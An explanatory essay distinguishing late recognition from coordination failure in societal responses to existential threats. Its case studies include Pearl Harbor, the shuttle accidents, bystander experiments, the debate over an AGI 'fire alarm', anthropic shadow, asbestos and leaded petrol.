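# How Societies Fail to Respond to Existential Threats: Late Recognition and Failure to Coordinate

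## What are the two failures, and how can they be told apart?

An existential threat is something that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's long-term prospects. The usual examples include a large asteroid, an engineered pandemic and nuclear war. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) notes that extinction is not the only way to lose those prospects. A collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recovered would also destroy them.

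Nobody has observed human extinction, so writers on the subject draw on smaller disasters, psychology and economics. They often explain failure in one of two ways. Either people notice the danger too late to stop it, or they understand it and know what would stop it but still do not act together. The two failures call for different precautions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend regular searches for unknown risks, and organisations in which warnings reach the people who decide, to guard against ignorance. They recommend dedicated institutions and helpful customs, within and between countries, to guard against failures to cooperate. A society that misjudges which failure it is prone to may therefore invest in detecting threats when it needs agreements to act on them.

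### The steps of a successful response

A society that averts an existential threat gets through five steps:

1. Evidence of the threat appears.
2. Experts accept it.
3. Decision-makers accept it.
4. Enough actors agree on a remedy, meaning a measure known to remove or greatly reduce the threat if enough of them adopt it.
5. They put the remedy in place before the response window closes.

The response window is the time between the first available evidence of a threat and the last moment when action would still prevent the catastrophe. For an asteroid, it opens when a telescope could first detect the object and closes when no available push could deflect it. The number of actors that counts as "enough" varies widely. One space agency might deflect an asteroid alone, while a ban on a dangerous kind of experiment may need the consent of every country able to run it.

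Late recognition is a failure in the first three steps. The actors who could stop a threat accept that it is real only when too little time remains to stop it. Whether they are late depends mostly on how much time the threat allows. A government can take thirty years to accept a danger that leaves a century to act and still be in time, but three weeks may be too long in a fast epidemic. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention pathogens with a long incubation period, which can spread widely before anyone notices the hazard.

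These early steps can go wrong separately. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study of intelligence warnings, judges a warning's success by how accurately and promptly analysts understood the threat, how well the warning reached the people who needed it, and how receptive those people were. Using public records on COVID-19 in the United Kingdom, Russian interference in the 2016 US election and the European Union's warnings before the annexation of Crimea, Ikani found that performance often varied a good deal across the three. It is therefore too simple to say that most governments "knew", because some officials may have understood the threat while others had only received a memo, and the minister may have heard the warning and not believed it.

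Coordination failure occurs at the fourth or fifth step of the chain, when actors who would all be better off acting together do not, because of their incentives or expectations. Each may hope to benefit from the others' efforts without contributing, or fear being the only one to contribute to a measure that works only if everyone joins. The term applies only if all of them would be better off. If a few people profit from a danger and would lose by its removal, the obstacle is a conflict of interest, which more trust would not resolve.

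Late recognition and failure to coordinate do not cover cases where the remedy is missing or does not work. Astronomers may spot an asteroid decades ahead and governments may agree within a week to deflect it, but there may still be no rocket that can move it.

### Four existing classifications

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence against risks. For the first layer, prevention, they sort risks by how many people create them and what those people know. An unseen risk is one that a few people create unknowingly, most plausibly through a new technology. A latent risk is one that many people create unknowingly. For example, builders used asbestos widely before anyone realised that it damaged health, and people burned fossil fuels on a large scale for many decades before they understood the effect on the climate. In a commons risk, many people know about the damage they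 are causing, but each bears only a small part of it and carries on. The scheme also includes natural risks, accidents, malicious acts and wars.

Latent and unseen risks are prone to late recognition, and commons risks to coordination failure, but the terms are not interchangeable. The classification describes the people who create a risk, who may not be the people able to stop it. Nobody creates an asteroid, for example, but every country may leave the search for asteroids to its neighbours. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that when too little is done to prevent a risk, the cause is likely to be a commons problem, whoever created the risk. A latent risk leads to late recognition only if people remain unaware of it until the response window has closed.

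An activity still counts as a latent risk, on their account, if the people engaged in it are largely unaware of the danger, even if they have suspicions or outsiders know more. Their article treats climate change as both a possible commons risk, because countries fail to act together, and a possible latent risk, because the climate could prove more sensitive than expected and continued fossil fuel use could set off a catastrophic shift.

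In his lecture *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003), the geographer Jared Diamond sorts failures by when they occur. A group may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, fail even to try to solve it, or try and not succeed. Carleton College's 2005 course outline has the same headings for chapter 14 of his book *Collapse*. The first two failures concern recognition. Norwegian settlers in Iceland failed to anticipate erosion when they cleared the forests as they would have done at home, where the soil is heavy clay. Icelandic soil is light volcanic ash, and within a few generations half of it had blown or washed into the sea. Diamond's main example of a problem that people still cannot perceive after it has arrived is global warming, because large swings from year to year hide a slow rise.

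Diamond's third failure is a mixture, and only part of it is a coordination problem in the strict sense. That part is the tragedy of the commons, in which each fisherman reasons that any fish he leaves will go to somebody else. The third failure also includes international logging companies that lease a forest, clear it and move to the next country. They have a conflict of interest, because they lose nothing by clearing the forest. Another example is people who live below a high dam. Their worry rises steadily over the last few miles towards the dam, but those directly beneath it say they have none. Diamond attributes this to psychological denial, which is closer to a failure of recognition.

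His fourth failure mostly covers problems that people have no remedy for. Farmers in Montana, for example, know about leafy spurge, a weed with roots twenty feet deep, but cannot get rid of it. Diamond also includes efforts that are "too little, begun too late". His example is Tasmania, where somebody illegally released 32 foxes. Environmentalists learned of the problem around March 2002 and begged the government to kill the animals before the breeding season, which they expected in July. The government debated until about June and then committed a million dollars. Neither ignorance nor a failure among independent actors describes this three-month delay very well, because the decision belonged to one government, which had the information, and a remedy existed.

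The missing step was prioritisation, which comes between believing in a threat and acting on it. Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, two writers on management, include it among the duties of organisations in *Predictable Surprises*, a book first published in 2004 about disasters that leaders should have seen coming. Irons (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise*, quotes them as saying that organisations must "recognize emerging threats, prioritize action, and mobilize available resources". The flooding of New Orleans in 2005 shows how wide the gap between belief and action can be. Irons cites a *Houston Chronicle* report from December 2001 that FEMA, the US emergency management agency, ranked a hurricane there among the three most likely and most catastrophic disasters facing the country.

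People can disagree about how much leaders must have known for a disaster to count as a predictable surprise. In *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006), Bazerman includes the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US government knew that terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and had tried to turn a hijacked Air France plane into a missile in 1994, and it had reports of lax screening at airports. It did not know that four airliners would be flown at New York and Washington, and Bazerman grants that it arguably could not have known. His standard requires only knowledge that a large disaster was coming, whatever its details. That is looser than many people would accept, and he expects readers to be sceptical. Mobilisation failure, too, only partly matches coordination failure, because a leader mobilising a company can give orders, whereas a government cannot order other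 governments to act.

Stefan Schubert approaches the matter from the other end and asks when a society is likely to "sleepwalk" into disaster, something he thinks people predict more often than it happens. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, lists five conditions that make it likelier:

1. The catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react.
2. It is unclear whether it will occur, or the relevant actors cannot easily observe it.
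3. People can observe it, but it is not salient enough to displace more immediate concerns.
4. Conflicts or free-riding (leaving others to pay) stand in the way.
5. The problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

He writes that the first two conditions, and "in a way" the third, have to do with observing the disaster in time, and the last two with the ability to act. He is right to hedge on the third, because a voter who has read about climate change but worries more about the rent has observed the threat without making it a priority. The last two conditions also need separating, since a treaty will not help with a problem that nobody can solve. Speed affects the ability to act as well as the ability to observe, because a fast catastrophe shortens the time for bargaining as much as the time for noticing.

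Set side by side, the four schemes agree fairly well at the two ends and disagree about the middle.

| Where the response breaks | Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Diamond | Bazerman and Watkins | Schubert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors do not accept the threat in time | Unseen and latent risks | Failure to anticipate or to perceive | Recognition | Too fast; hard to observe |
| They accept it but rank it low | No separate class | Failure to try (short-term focus) | Prioritisation | Not salient enough |
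| They want a remedy but do not act together | Commons risks; some wars | Failure to try (tragedy of the commons) | Mobilisation, in part | Conflict and free-riding |
| The remedy is missing or does not work | Outside the scheme | Failure to succeed | No separate stage | Technically too hard |

The second row shows that the two failures do not cover every case. A threat that everyone accepts but nobody ranks highly is not late recognition as defined above, and it is a coordination failure only if the low ranking comes from what each actor expects of the others. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) draws the line differently in *The tragedy of the uncommons*. He contrasts the commons problem, in which individual incentives lead people to harm one another, with the "misperception and mismanagement" of rare catastrophic risks, grouping poor perception with poor management. He adds that societies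 can overcome commons problems if they learn through experience to act collectively. They cannot learn to prevent extinction this way, because they will have no earlier extinction to learn from.

### Two test questions

Individual cases are harder to classify than types of case, because people can partly notice a problem. *Missed opportunities* (Harvard Gazette, 2014) reports an example from Bazerman's own life. He was pressured to alter his testimony as an expert witness. Six weeks later, he read that another expert in the case had faced the same pressure, and only then realised that this might be witness tampering and had called for decisive action. Bazerman thinks the answer to whether someone failed to notice or noticed and failed to act is "often somewhere in the middle".

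Two questions make the middle easier to handle. They come from none of the works above and are only a working device.

1. Would the same actors have acted in time if they had known earlier?
2. Would a single decision-maker, with the same knowledge at the same dates, have acted in time?

A yes to the first question means that earlier recognition alone would have prevented the disaster, and a yes to the second means that better coordination alone would have.

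Suppose that everyone alive lives in ten villages below a lake held back by a wall of ice. The first cracks appear in year 0, and the wall will burst in year 10. A drainage channel would save everyone but takes two years to dig, so the response window is eight years. The villagers accept the danger in year 5, then argue for four years over how many diggers each village should send. They start work in year 9 and drown with the channel half finished.

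If the villagers had taken the cracks seriously at once, the same four-year argument would have ended in year 4 and the channel would have been ready in year 6, so the first answer is yes. The second answer is also yes, because a single ruler of all ten villages, even if convinced no earlier than year 5, would have had nobody to argue with and would have finished in year 7. The five years of disbelief and four of argument added up to nine, one more than the window allowed. A large enough cut in either would have saved the villagers, so it makes no sense to ask which delay was the real cause. Bazerman warns against settling on one explanation in this way, and gives the example of the dispute over whether promiscuity or lack of birth control causes teenage pregnancy, when both clearly do.

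Other figures give other answers.

| Villagers accept the danger | Argument lasts | Digging takes | Known earlier? | Single ruler? | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 4 years | 2 years | Yes | Yes | Both delays together |
| Year 9 | 4 years | 2 years | Yes | No | Recognition |
| Year 5 | For ever | 2 years | No | Yes | Coordination |
| Year 9 | For ever | 2 years | No | No | Each, sufficient alone |
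| Year 5 | 4 years | 12 years | No | No | No remedy in time |

Both answers are no in each of the last two rows, but the causes are quite different, so two noes do not show that the remedy was missing. We can tell the two cases apart by changing both things at once and imagining a single ruler who believed the cracks in year 0. That ruler saves everyone in the fourth row, but in the fifth the channel is still two years from completion when the ice gives way.

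The answer to the second question also depends on whom the imagined ruler replaces. If the Tasmanian government counts as one actor, it was already the single decision-maker, and its three-month delay was a matter of priorities. But within the government, each department might have left the foxes to another. Irons describes this pattern in large organisations, where separate units encourage staff to let someone else deal with a problem they have all recognised. The same delay can thus be a failure of priority if the actors are states and a failure of coordination if they are departments, so the test gives a usable answer only after one specifies the actors.

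## Why do societies recognise threats late?

### Warnings lost among other messages

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, though not a threat of extinction, is a good case for studying late recognition because the US Congress later published 39 volumes of evidence on it. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) used this evidence to reconstruct what American officials had known. The United States could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Wohlstetter thought it had never before had such a complete intelligence picture of an enemy. It had the relevant signals but missed the attack because of "a plethora of irrelevant ones" (quoted in the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*).

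Some intelligence reports pointed to Pearl Harbor. Others, as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts, pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and all of them competed for attention with messages about the war in Europe. Analysts expected a Japanese attack on 30 November or 7 December and accurately listed its British and Dutch targets, but none of their last estimates included Pearl Harbor.

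Even good analysts struggle to pick out real threats when very few reports concern one. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive in a month and ten of them concern a real attack. An analyst who flags 90% of those ten and only 5% of the rest will flag just over 500 reports, of which nine concern the attack. Collecting twice as many reports of the same quality would double the number flagged without raising the proportion that concern a real attack.

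American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. They had gone on alert three times that year, on 17 June, 25 July and 16 October, and these earlier scares lowered their guard. Because of secrecy, only a few people saw the decoded messages, and each assumed that the others had drawn the same conclusions. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces a foreword in which the economist Thomas Schelling lists dangers that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" among the sources of surprise. Within the government, this comes close to a coordination failure. For the United States as a whole, however, it was a failure of recognition, because the country needed nobody else's agreement to put its own fleet on guard.

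Wohlstetter concluded that better intelligence would never provide certainty, so defence plans must work without it. L. B. Kirkpatrick, who reviewed her book for the CIA, thought this too gloomy, because the growth of American intelligence after the war had removed many of the weaknesses she described. The attacks of September 2001, which American intelligence failed to prevent, are evidence against his view.

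### Anomalies that come to seem normal

Warnings of industrial disasters often accumulate over years, compared with months before Pearl Harbor, and people see them at work every week. The British sociologist Barry Turner studied public inquiries into three disasters in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976) and called this stage the incubation period. In his account, an organisation begins with shared beliefs about what is dangerous and takes precautions based on them. Events then contradict these beliefs, but nobody notices the events or understands what they mean. Eventually an incident exposes the gap in the precautions, and the disaster follows immediately. The organisation revises its beliefs only afterwards.

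*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, lists his reasons why people miss such events:

- Rigid beliefs lead them to disregard complaints from outsiders, or a conspicuous problem (a "decoy") distracts them from a larger one.
- Information goes astray in complicated situations.
- Safety rules fall out of date, and nobody notices when people break them.
- People are reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a danger as it emerges.

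Turner later added the role of power to this explanation. Powerful groups can decide which hazards are officially recognised, so people who see the situation differently may lose the argument even when they are right.

Another sociologist, Diane Vaughan, found in *System Effects* that both of NASA's space shuttle accidents had long incubation periods. Challenger broke up in 1986 after O-rings, the seals in the joints of its booster rockets, failed. Columbia broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam struck it. The shuttle's designers had predicted neither eroded O-rings nor flying foam, so the first instance of each violated the specification. Engineers reviewed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and launched again. At the next review, they used the previous decision as their standard, so NASA came to accept slightly larger departures from the design each time.

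The pattern of damage to the shuttle's joint seals encouraged engineers to accept it. After a flight with damage there was often one with little or none, which persuaded them that they had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Others recurred so often that engineers took them as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that engineers had added a heat-resistant putty to help seal the joints, and the shuttle kept returning. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

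Everyone at NASA knew about both problems, so concealment explains very little here. The agency stopped flights for faults it recognised as clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct. But it would not disrupt the launch schedule for a thorough study of an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior officials might have overruled the engineers, but they depended on them for information, so the formal review before each launch tended to confirm what the project teams already believed.

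NASA also read too much into its successes. Before Challenger, it had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. But even if the chance of a loss had been 4% on every flight, there would still have been about a 38% chance (0.96^24) of 24 safe flights in a row. The record was enough to rule out a much higher risk, but not a loss about once in every 25 flights.

Charles Perrow, who also wrote about accidents in complex systems, pointed out that investigators examine the systems that failed and not similar systems that did not. Many organisations presumably tolerate odd readings for decades and are right to do so. So although Turner and Vaughan explain convincingly how recognition can fail, nobody can calculate from their cases how often it does.

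### When is a warning worth giving?

Even someone who has found the real signal must decide whether it is strong enough to report. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, and assume that a warning would prevent the catastrophe. A false alarm costs *C*, which covers things like needless evacuations and lost work. A missed catastrophe costs *M*, meaning the harm that a warning would have averted. The average costs of the two choices are:

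- warning: (1 − *p*) × *C*
- silence: *p* × *M*

Warning is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*C* + *M*) > *C*, and so:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If a missed catastrophe does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, society should want to hear about any threat with at least a 0.1% chance of being real, even though a threat at that threshold is 99.9% likely to be nothing.

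The person who must give the warning often faces different costs. An official might pay 1 for a false alarm, in ridicule or a stalled career, and only 4 for staying silent before a real disaster, because afterwards it is easy to say that nobody could have known. The same formula then gives 1/5, or 20%. At any probability between 0.1% and 20%, society would benefit from a warning that the official has good personal reasons not to give. Take a threat with a probability of 5%:

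| | Average cost of warning | Average cost of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 0.95 | 49.95 | Warn |
| Official | 0.95 | 0.20 | Stay silent |

This official understands the evidence and is not hiding it for profit. If the threat is extinction, the official would not even be blamed for staying silent, because nobody would be left to hold an inquiry. Deliberate concealment and manufactured doubt are a different problem, discussed under cooperation below.

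Schelling's foreword describes an even higher threshold. He says people tend not to act in an emergency until they are certain it is one, and by then they have generally missed their chance. If being certain means 99% confidence, people who wait for it are acting as though a false alarm were 99 times worse than the disaster, a ratio hardly anyone would defend if asked directly.

A threshold this low would produce many false alarms, though. If 1,000 separate threats each had a probability of 0.1%, an agency that warned about all of them would be wrong about 999 times for each time it was right, and the public would reasonably start to ignore it. If each false alarm made people one percentage point less likely to heed a later, genuine warning, society would lose about another 10 units (1% of 999). The total loss from a false alarm would then be about 11 units instead of 1, and the threshold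 would rise from 0.1% to roughly 1.1%, still far below the official's 20%.

A smaller first response partly avoids this difficulty. Sending two investigators to look at a report might cost 0.01, which lowers the threshold for that step to about 0.001%, and it need not alarm anybody. The simple rule also leaves out the option of waiting. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Pate-Cornell, 2015) analyses whether an intelligence analyst should alert a decision-maker now or wait until more is known, using Pearl Harbor as its example. Waiting can make sense if much better evidence will arrive while there is still time to respond. But an official who feared embarrassment would also wait, so it is hard to tell whether a delay is prudent.

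### The smoke-filled room

Fear of embarrassment does not require a career to protect. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, studied how people respond to a possible danger in company. Participants filled in questionnaires in a waiting room while smoke entered through a vent in the wall. Some were alone. Others sat with two actors who, according to Academy 4SC's *The Smoky Room Experiment*, shrugged at the smoke and went back to work. A third set sat in groups of three, all of them genuine participants. A psychology textbook from Macmillan gives much the same results as Academy 4SC:

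| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 75% |
| One participant with two passive actors | 10% |
| Three genuine participants | 38% |

The last figure refers to groups, and there were only eight. In five of them nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make people cough. If three people each had an independent 75% chance of reporting it, all three would stay silent only 1.6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), so about 98% of groups should have raised the alarm. Eight groups are too few for the 38% to be precise, but chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large.

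The two main explanations are that people hide their fear to avoid looking frightened, and that they see everyone else is calm and conclude that the smoke is harmless. Latané and Darley leaned towards the second. The difference matters because better evidence could correct a mistaken conclusion, but someone who is hiding their fear mainly needs somebody else to move first.

In a companion experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four unseen people could hear it too. Those who thought others were listening responded more slowly, and according to Macmillan, only 31% of those who thought there were four others tried to help before the seizure ended. They held back because they felt less responsible. Calm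 faces cannot have misled them, because they could not see the others. This makes the seizure experiment closer to a failure to coordinate than to late recognition, which the smoke experiment shows on a small scale.

Neither result means that crowds are always passive. The podcast Skeptoid describes a later study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time, and intervention was most likely where there were the most bystanders. But a street fight is easy to recognise, whereas smoke from a vent might be steam. Other people's calm probably does the most harm when a danger is ambiguous, as an unfamiliar threat to civilisation usually is at first.

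### Will there be a fire alarm for advanced AI?

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), applies the smoke experiment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. People leave when it rings because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects no event to do the same for AGI before it is too late.

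Yudkowsky's first reason is that even the inventors of a technology can fail to foresee it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he oversaw one in 1942. People outside the leading project know even less. Yudkowsky thinks many experts judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels with today's tools. Work at the frontier always feels hard, so that feeling will not change in time to serve as a warning.

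He also expects the significance of every milestone to be open to argument. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mainly that a machine could play chess well without much general intelligence. Sceptics can say that the next achievement doesn't require much either, and they will sometimes be right.

Yudkowsky offers some evidence that confident forecasts have little basis. At a conference where prominent researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers, who estimated that machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people in 121 years. A randomly chosen subset, asked about every task instead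 of every occupation, said 44 years, so a small change in the questions moved the estimate by 77 years. A commenter on the essay suggested that part of this gap arose because the first group had just been asked to date a series of specific jobs and may have put full automation later to be consistent.

Under the alarm rule, an expert can think a danger unlikely and still have ample reason to prepare for it, as the Fermi example illustrates. Being 90% confident that something is impossible leaves a 10% chance that it will happen, which is a hundred times the 0.1% threshold worked out above. This reasoning does not depend on anyone's forecast being right.

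*Beyond fire alarms* (Katja Grace, 2021) disputes the account of how people escape danger. Often nobody leaves when a real fire alarm rings. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace suspects that alarms help mainly by waking people or alerting those who have not seen the fire. In large institutions, people also leave because somebody in authority will be angry if they stay.

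In her view, societies usually respond to danger gradually. A few people worry early and accept the embarrassment, others investigate, and concern spreads as evidence accumulates. Scientists' worries about recombinant DNA (genetic material joined together in the laboratory) grew this way, despite opposition from colleagues, and led to the Asilomar conference. The threat to the ozone layer also didn't become common knowledge at a single moment, although a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted several countries to ban the chemicals responsible.

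Yudkowsky has been largely right about milestones. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that people once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was near, and that AI has since passed all of them without most people drawing that conclusion. Harmful incidents involving AI, discussed later, might alarm people more than achievements do. But his argument shows only that no sign will convince everyone, and Grace's examples show that enough people can act without one. Her gradual process needs time, and she admits it does not look "obviously up to the challenge". It works better for a threat like ozone depletion, which gave researchers years to argue, than for one that could arrive within months of the first persuasive evidence.

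The comparison with the smoky room experiment also fails in a way that neither of them emphasises. A worried participant could leave the room without penalty or anyone's permission, but nobody can get away from dangerous AI that somebody else is building. Even if a perfect alarm warned people of the danger, they would still have to act together.

Grace observes that people build fire alarms. They decide in advance how much smoke should trigger the alarm and what everyone should do when they hear it. A government could likewise choose a measurable danger sign and commit to a response before the sign appears. People can write such a policy without looking frightened, because there is no emergency yet.

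### Threats with no track record

Societies cannot test a warning system on a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, and, as Wiener observed, no society can learn from its own earlier extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that the historical record is also misleading, because we can only look back on a history that we survived.

If a huge asteroid struck 500 of 1,000 Earth-like planets, and nine in ten impacts killed everyone, 550 planets would still be inhabited, 50 of which had been hit. Survivors would find past impacts on only 9% of the inhabited planets, although the true rate was 50%. If every impact had killed everyone, survivors would find none, however common impacts were. On this argument, people who judge the risk of such events by how often they have happened will underestimate it, and the error will be worst for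 the deadliest events.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas replied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that no such bias arises. His argument counts our own survival as evidence. Suppose the chance of an impact that kills everyone is either 50% or 1%, and we initially think these equally likely. People survive half the time in the dangerous case and 99% of the time in the safe one. Survivors should therefore lower the probability of the dangerous case from 50% to about 34% (0.50 divided by 1.49). An astronomer watching their planet from a safe distance would reach the same figure. On this view, the clean record is evidence of safety and needs no correction for bias.

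The dispute is about whether our own existence counts as evidence. It seems natural that it should, since someone who survives a round of Russian roulette with a gun they have not inspected has some reason to think it held few bullets. But applied without limit, the same principle appears to favour any theory on which more people exist, and many philosophers find that hard to accept.

New technologies pose a problem even if Thomas is right, because their clean records are short. A technology with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still have about a 45% chance of getting through its first 80 years without one. Astronomers can check the Earth's history of asteroid impacts against the craters on the Moon, where impacts leave a record without killing anyone. There is no comparable record for engineered pathogens or new kinds of AI.

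## How late was recognition in past cases, and how many warnings were false?

There are good records, though, of how slowly people responded to lesser dangers. *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume on hazards such as asbestos, explains that the editors asked each case study's contributor when the first credible scientific warning appeared, and what regulators did about it and when. A second volume followed in 2013.

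The table below applies similar questions to five cases. It gives separate dates for experts and officials because they often accept a danger at different times. The middle dates are matters of judgement, and the choice of some of them affects which interval is longest.

| Case | First credible warning | Experts accept | Officials accept | Effective action | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
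| Asbestosis, UK | 1898 | 1930 | 1931 | 1999 | Officials to action, 68 years |
| Asbestos cancer (mesothelioma), UK | 1960 | 1964 | 1979 | 1999 | Officials to action, 20 years |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1922 | 1966 | 1973 | 1995 | Warning to experts, 44 years |
| Nuclear winter, US | 1982 | 1985, in part | 1985, in part | None aimed at it | Officials to action, 41 years so far |
| COVID-19, US | 31 December 2019 | 24 January 2020 | 31 January 2020 | 13 March 2020 | Officials to action, 42 days |

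### Asbestos

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give asbestos as an example of a risk that people create unknowingly, but this is true only of its early history. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that officials ignored her report and two similar ones that followed, although nobody had refuted them. In 1906 a doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. The inquiry did not check the story, and it left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

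The same doctor said that employers now took more trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely to occur. People repeated this argument for decades, and it was hard to disprove. Asbestos diseases take roughly 10 to 40 years to appear, so the workers falling ill at any given time had breathed the dustier air of the past. By the time anyone could measure the effect of a given period's conditions, conditions had improved again. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, workers took reassurance from the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, but this overlooked the colleagues who had died of asbestos disease.

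The first health survey of asbestos workers, in 1930, covered 363 people. It found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with the material for at least 20 years and in none of those who had worked with it for less than four. The government regulated dust the following year, but it brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process, although insulation workers and others who used the product faced greater risks. Even if the tighter rules of 1969 count as effective action, they came 38 years after officials accepted the danger, which is longer than the 32 years it took to convince experts.

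Meanwhile, doctors had found a second danger, mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. A South African study published in 1960 found earlier asbestos exposure in all but two of 47 cases. Some of the victims had played on waste dumps as children. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused the disease, yet imports into what is now the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s. Britain set a dust limit in 1969 without taking cancer into account. In 1979 an official inquiry recommended banning blue asbestos, which the industry had already withdrawn. Substitutes for most uses were available by then, and some American oil refineries had used one of them, mineral wool, since the 1940s.

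A Dutch study estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have avoided about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030, and 41 billion of the 67 billion guilders in costs. Consultants produced the estimate for Greenpeace Netherlands, a campaigning group, though the totals came from a Dutch ministry. On these figures, about a third of the victims would have fallen ill even with a ban in 1965, presumably because many had already breathed the fibres. The time to protect them had run out before experts agreed on the cause, or soon after.

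The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* emphasises the hundred years between Deane's report and the British decision to ban white asbestos in 1998. A review, *Asbestos and disease* (2024), dates the early warnings to the 1930s, which would remove almost all of the delay in recognising asbestosis, but not the delay in acting. In the United States, too, action lagged behind official acceptance of the danger. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to phase out most asbestos products in 1989, but a company backed by trade associations defeated the rule in court, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*

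### Leaded petrol

Experts took longer to accept the danger of leaded petrol. In the early 1920s General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped petrol from igniting too early in its engines. A chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would linger at street level on busy roads. When asked about this, General Motors' chief chemist replied that the company had given the question "very serious consideration", though it had no experimental data.

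Several workers making the lead additive for petrol died in 1924, and the government called a conference the following May. Needleman and Gee write in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted at the conference that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. A scientific committee then spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and urged the government to continue the research. The Public Health Service never did, and industry paid for all studies of the additive for the next 40 years.

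Those studies lacked a proper comparison group. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading toxicologist, compared workers who handled the additive with other workers in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and fairly harmless. When critics objected that everyone in the plant was exposed, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too, which seemed to confirm his view.

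Clair Patterson, a geochemist, exposed the mistake in 1965. When he measured the age of the Earth from minerals, he had to take extreme care to keep stray lead out of his samples, and he began to ask where it came from. He and his colleagues concluded from Greenland ice, ancient mummies and other evidence that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. The Mexican farmers had been contaminated too. A hazard that reaches everybody is hard to recognise because there is no unexposed group for comparison.

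The table dates expert acceptance to 1966, when the Surgeon General told a Senate hearing that children and pregnant women might be especially vulnerable to lead. This is an early choice, because in 1980 a British government committee still could not reach clear conclusions about how small amounts of lead affect children's intelligence. A later date would make the first interval even longer.

The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a phased reduction of lead in petrol in 1973, and the United States finished removing it in 1995, but much of the benefit came earlier. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Needleman was one of the researchers in this dispute, so his account is not neutral, but *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review in a World Health Organization journal, also reports that the decline in blood lead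 closely matched the decline in leaded petrol use.

Concern about health was only part of the reason lead was removed from American petrol. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters to meet new limits on exhaust fumes, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. Most petrol would therefore probably have become lead-free even if doctors had never agreed about lead's effects on children. The agency's medical officers still pressed for a separate health standard, in case somebody invented a converter that could tolerate lead.

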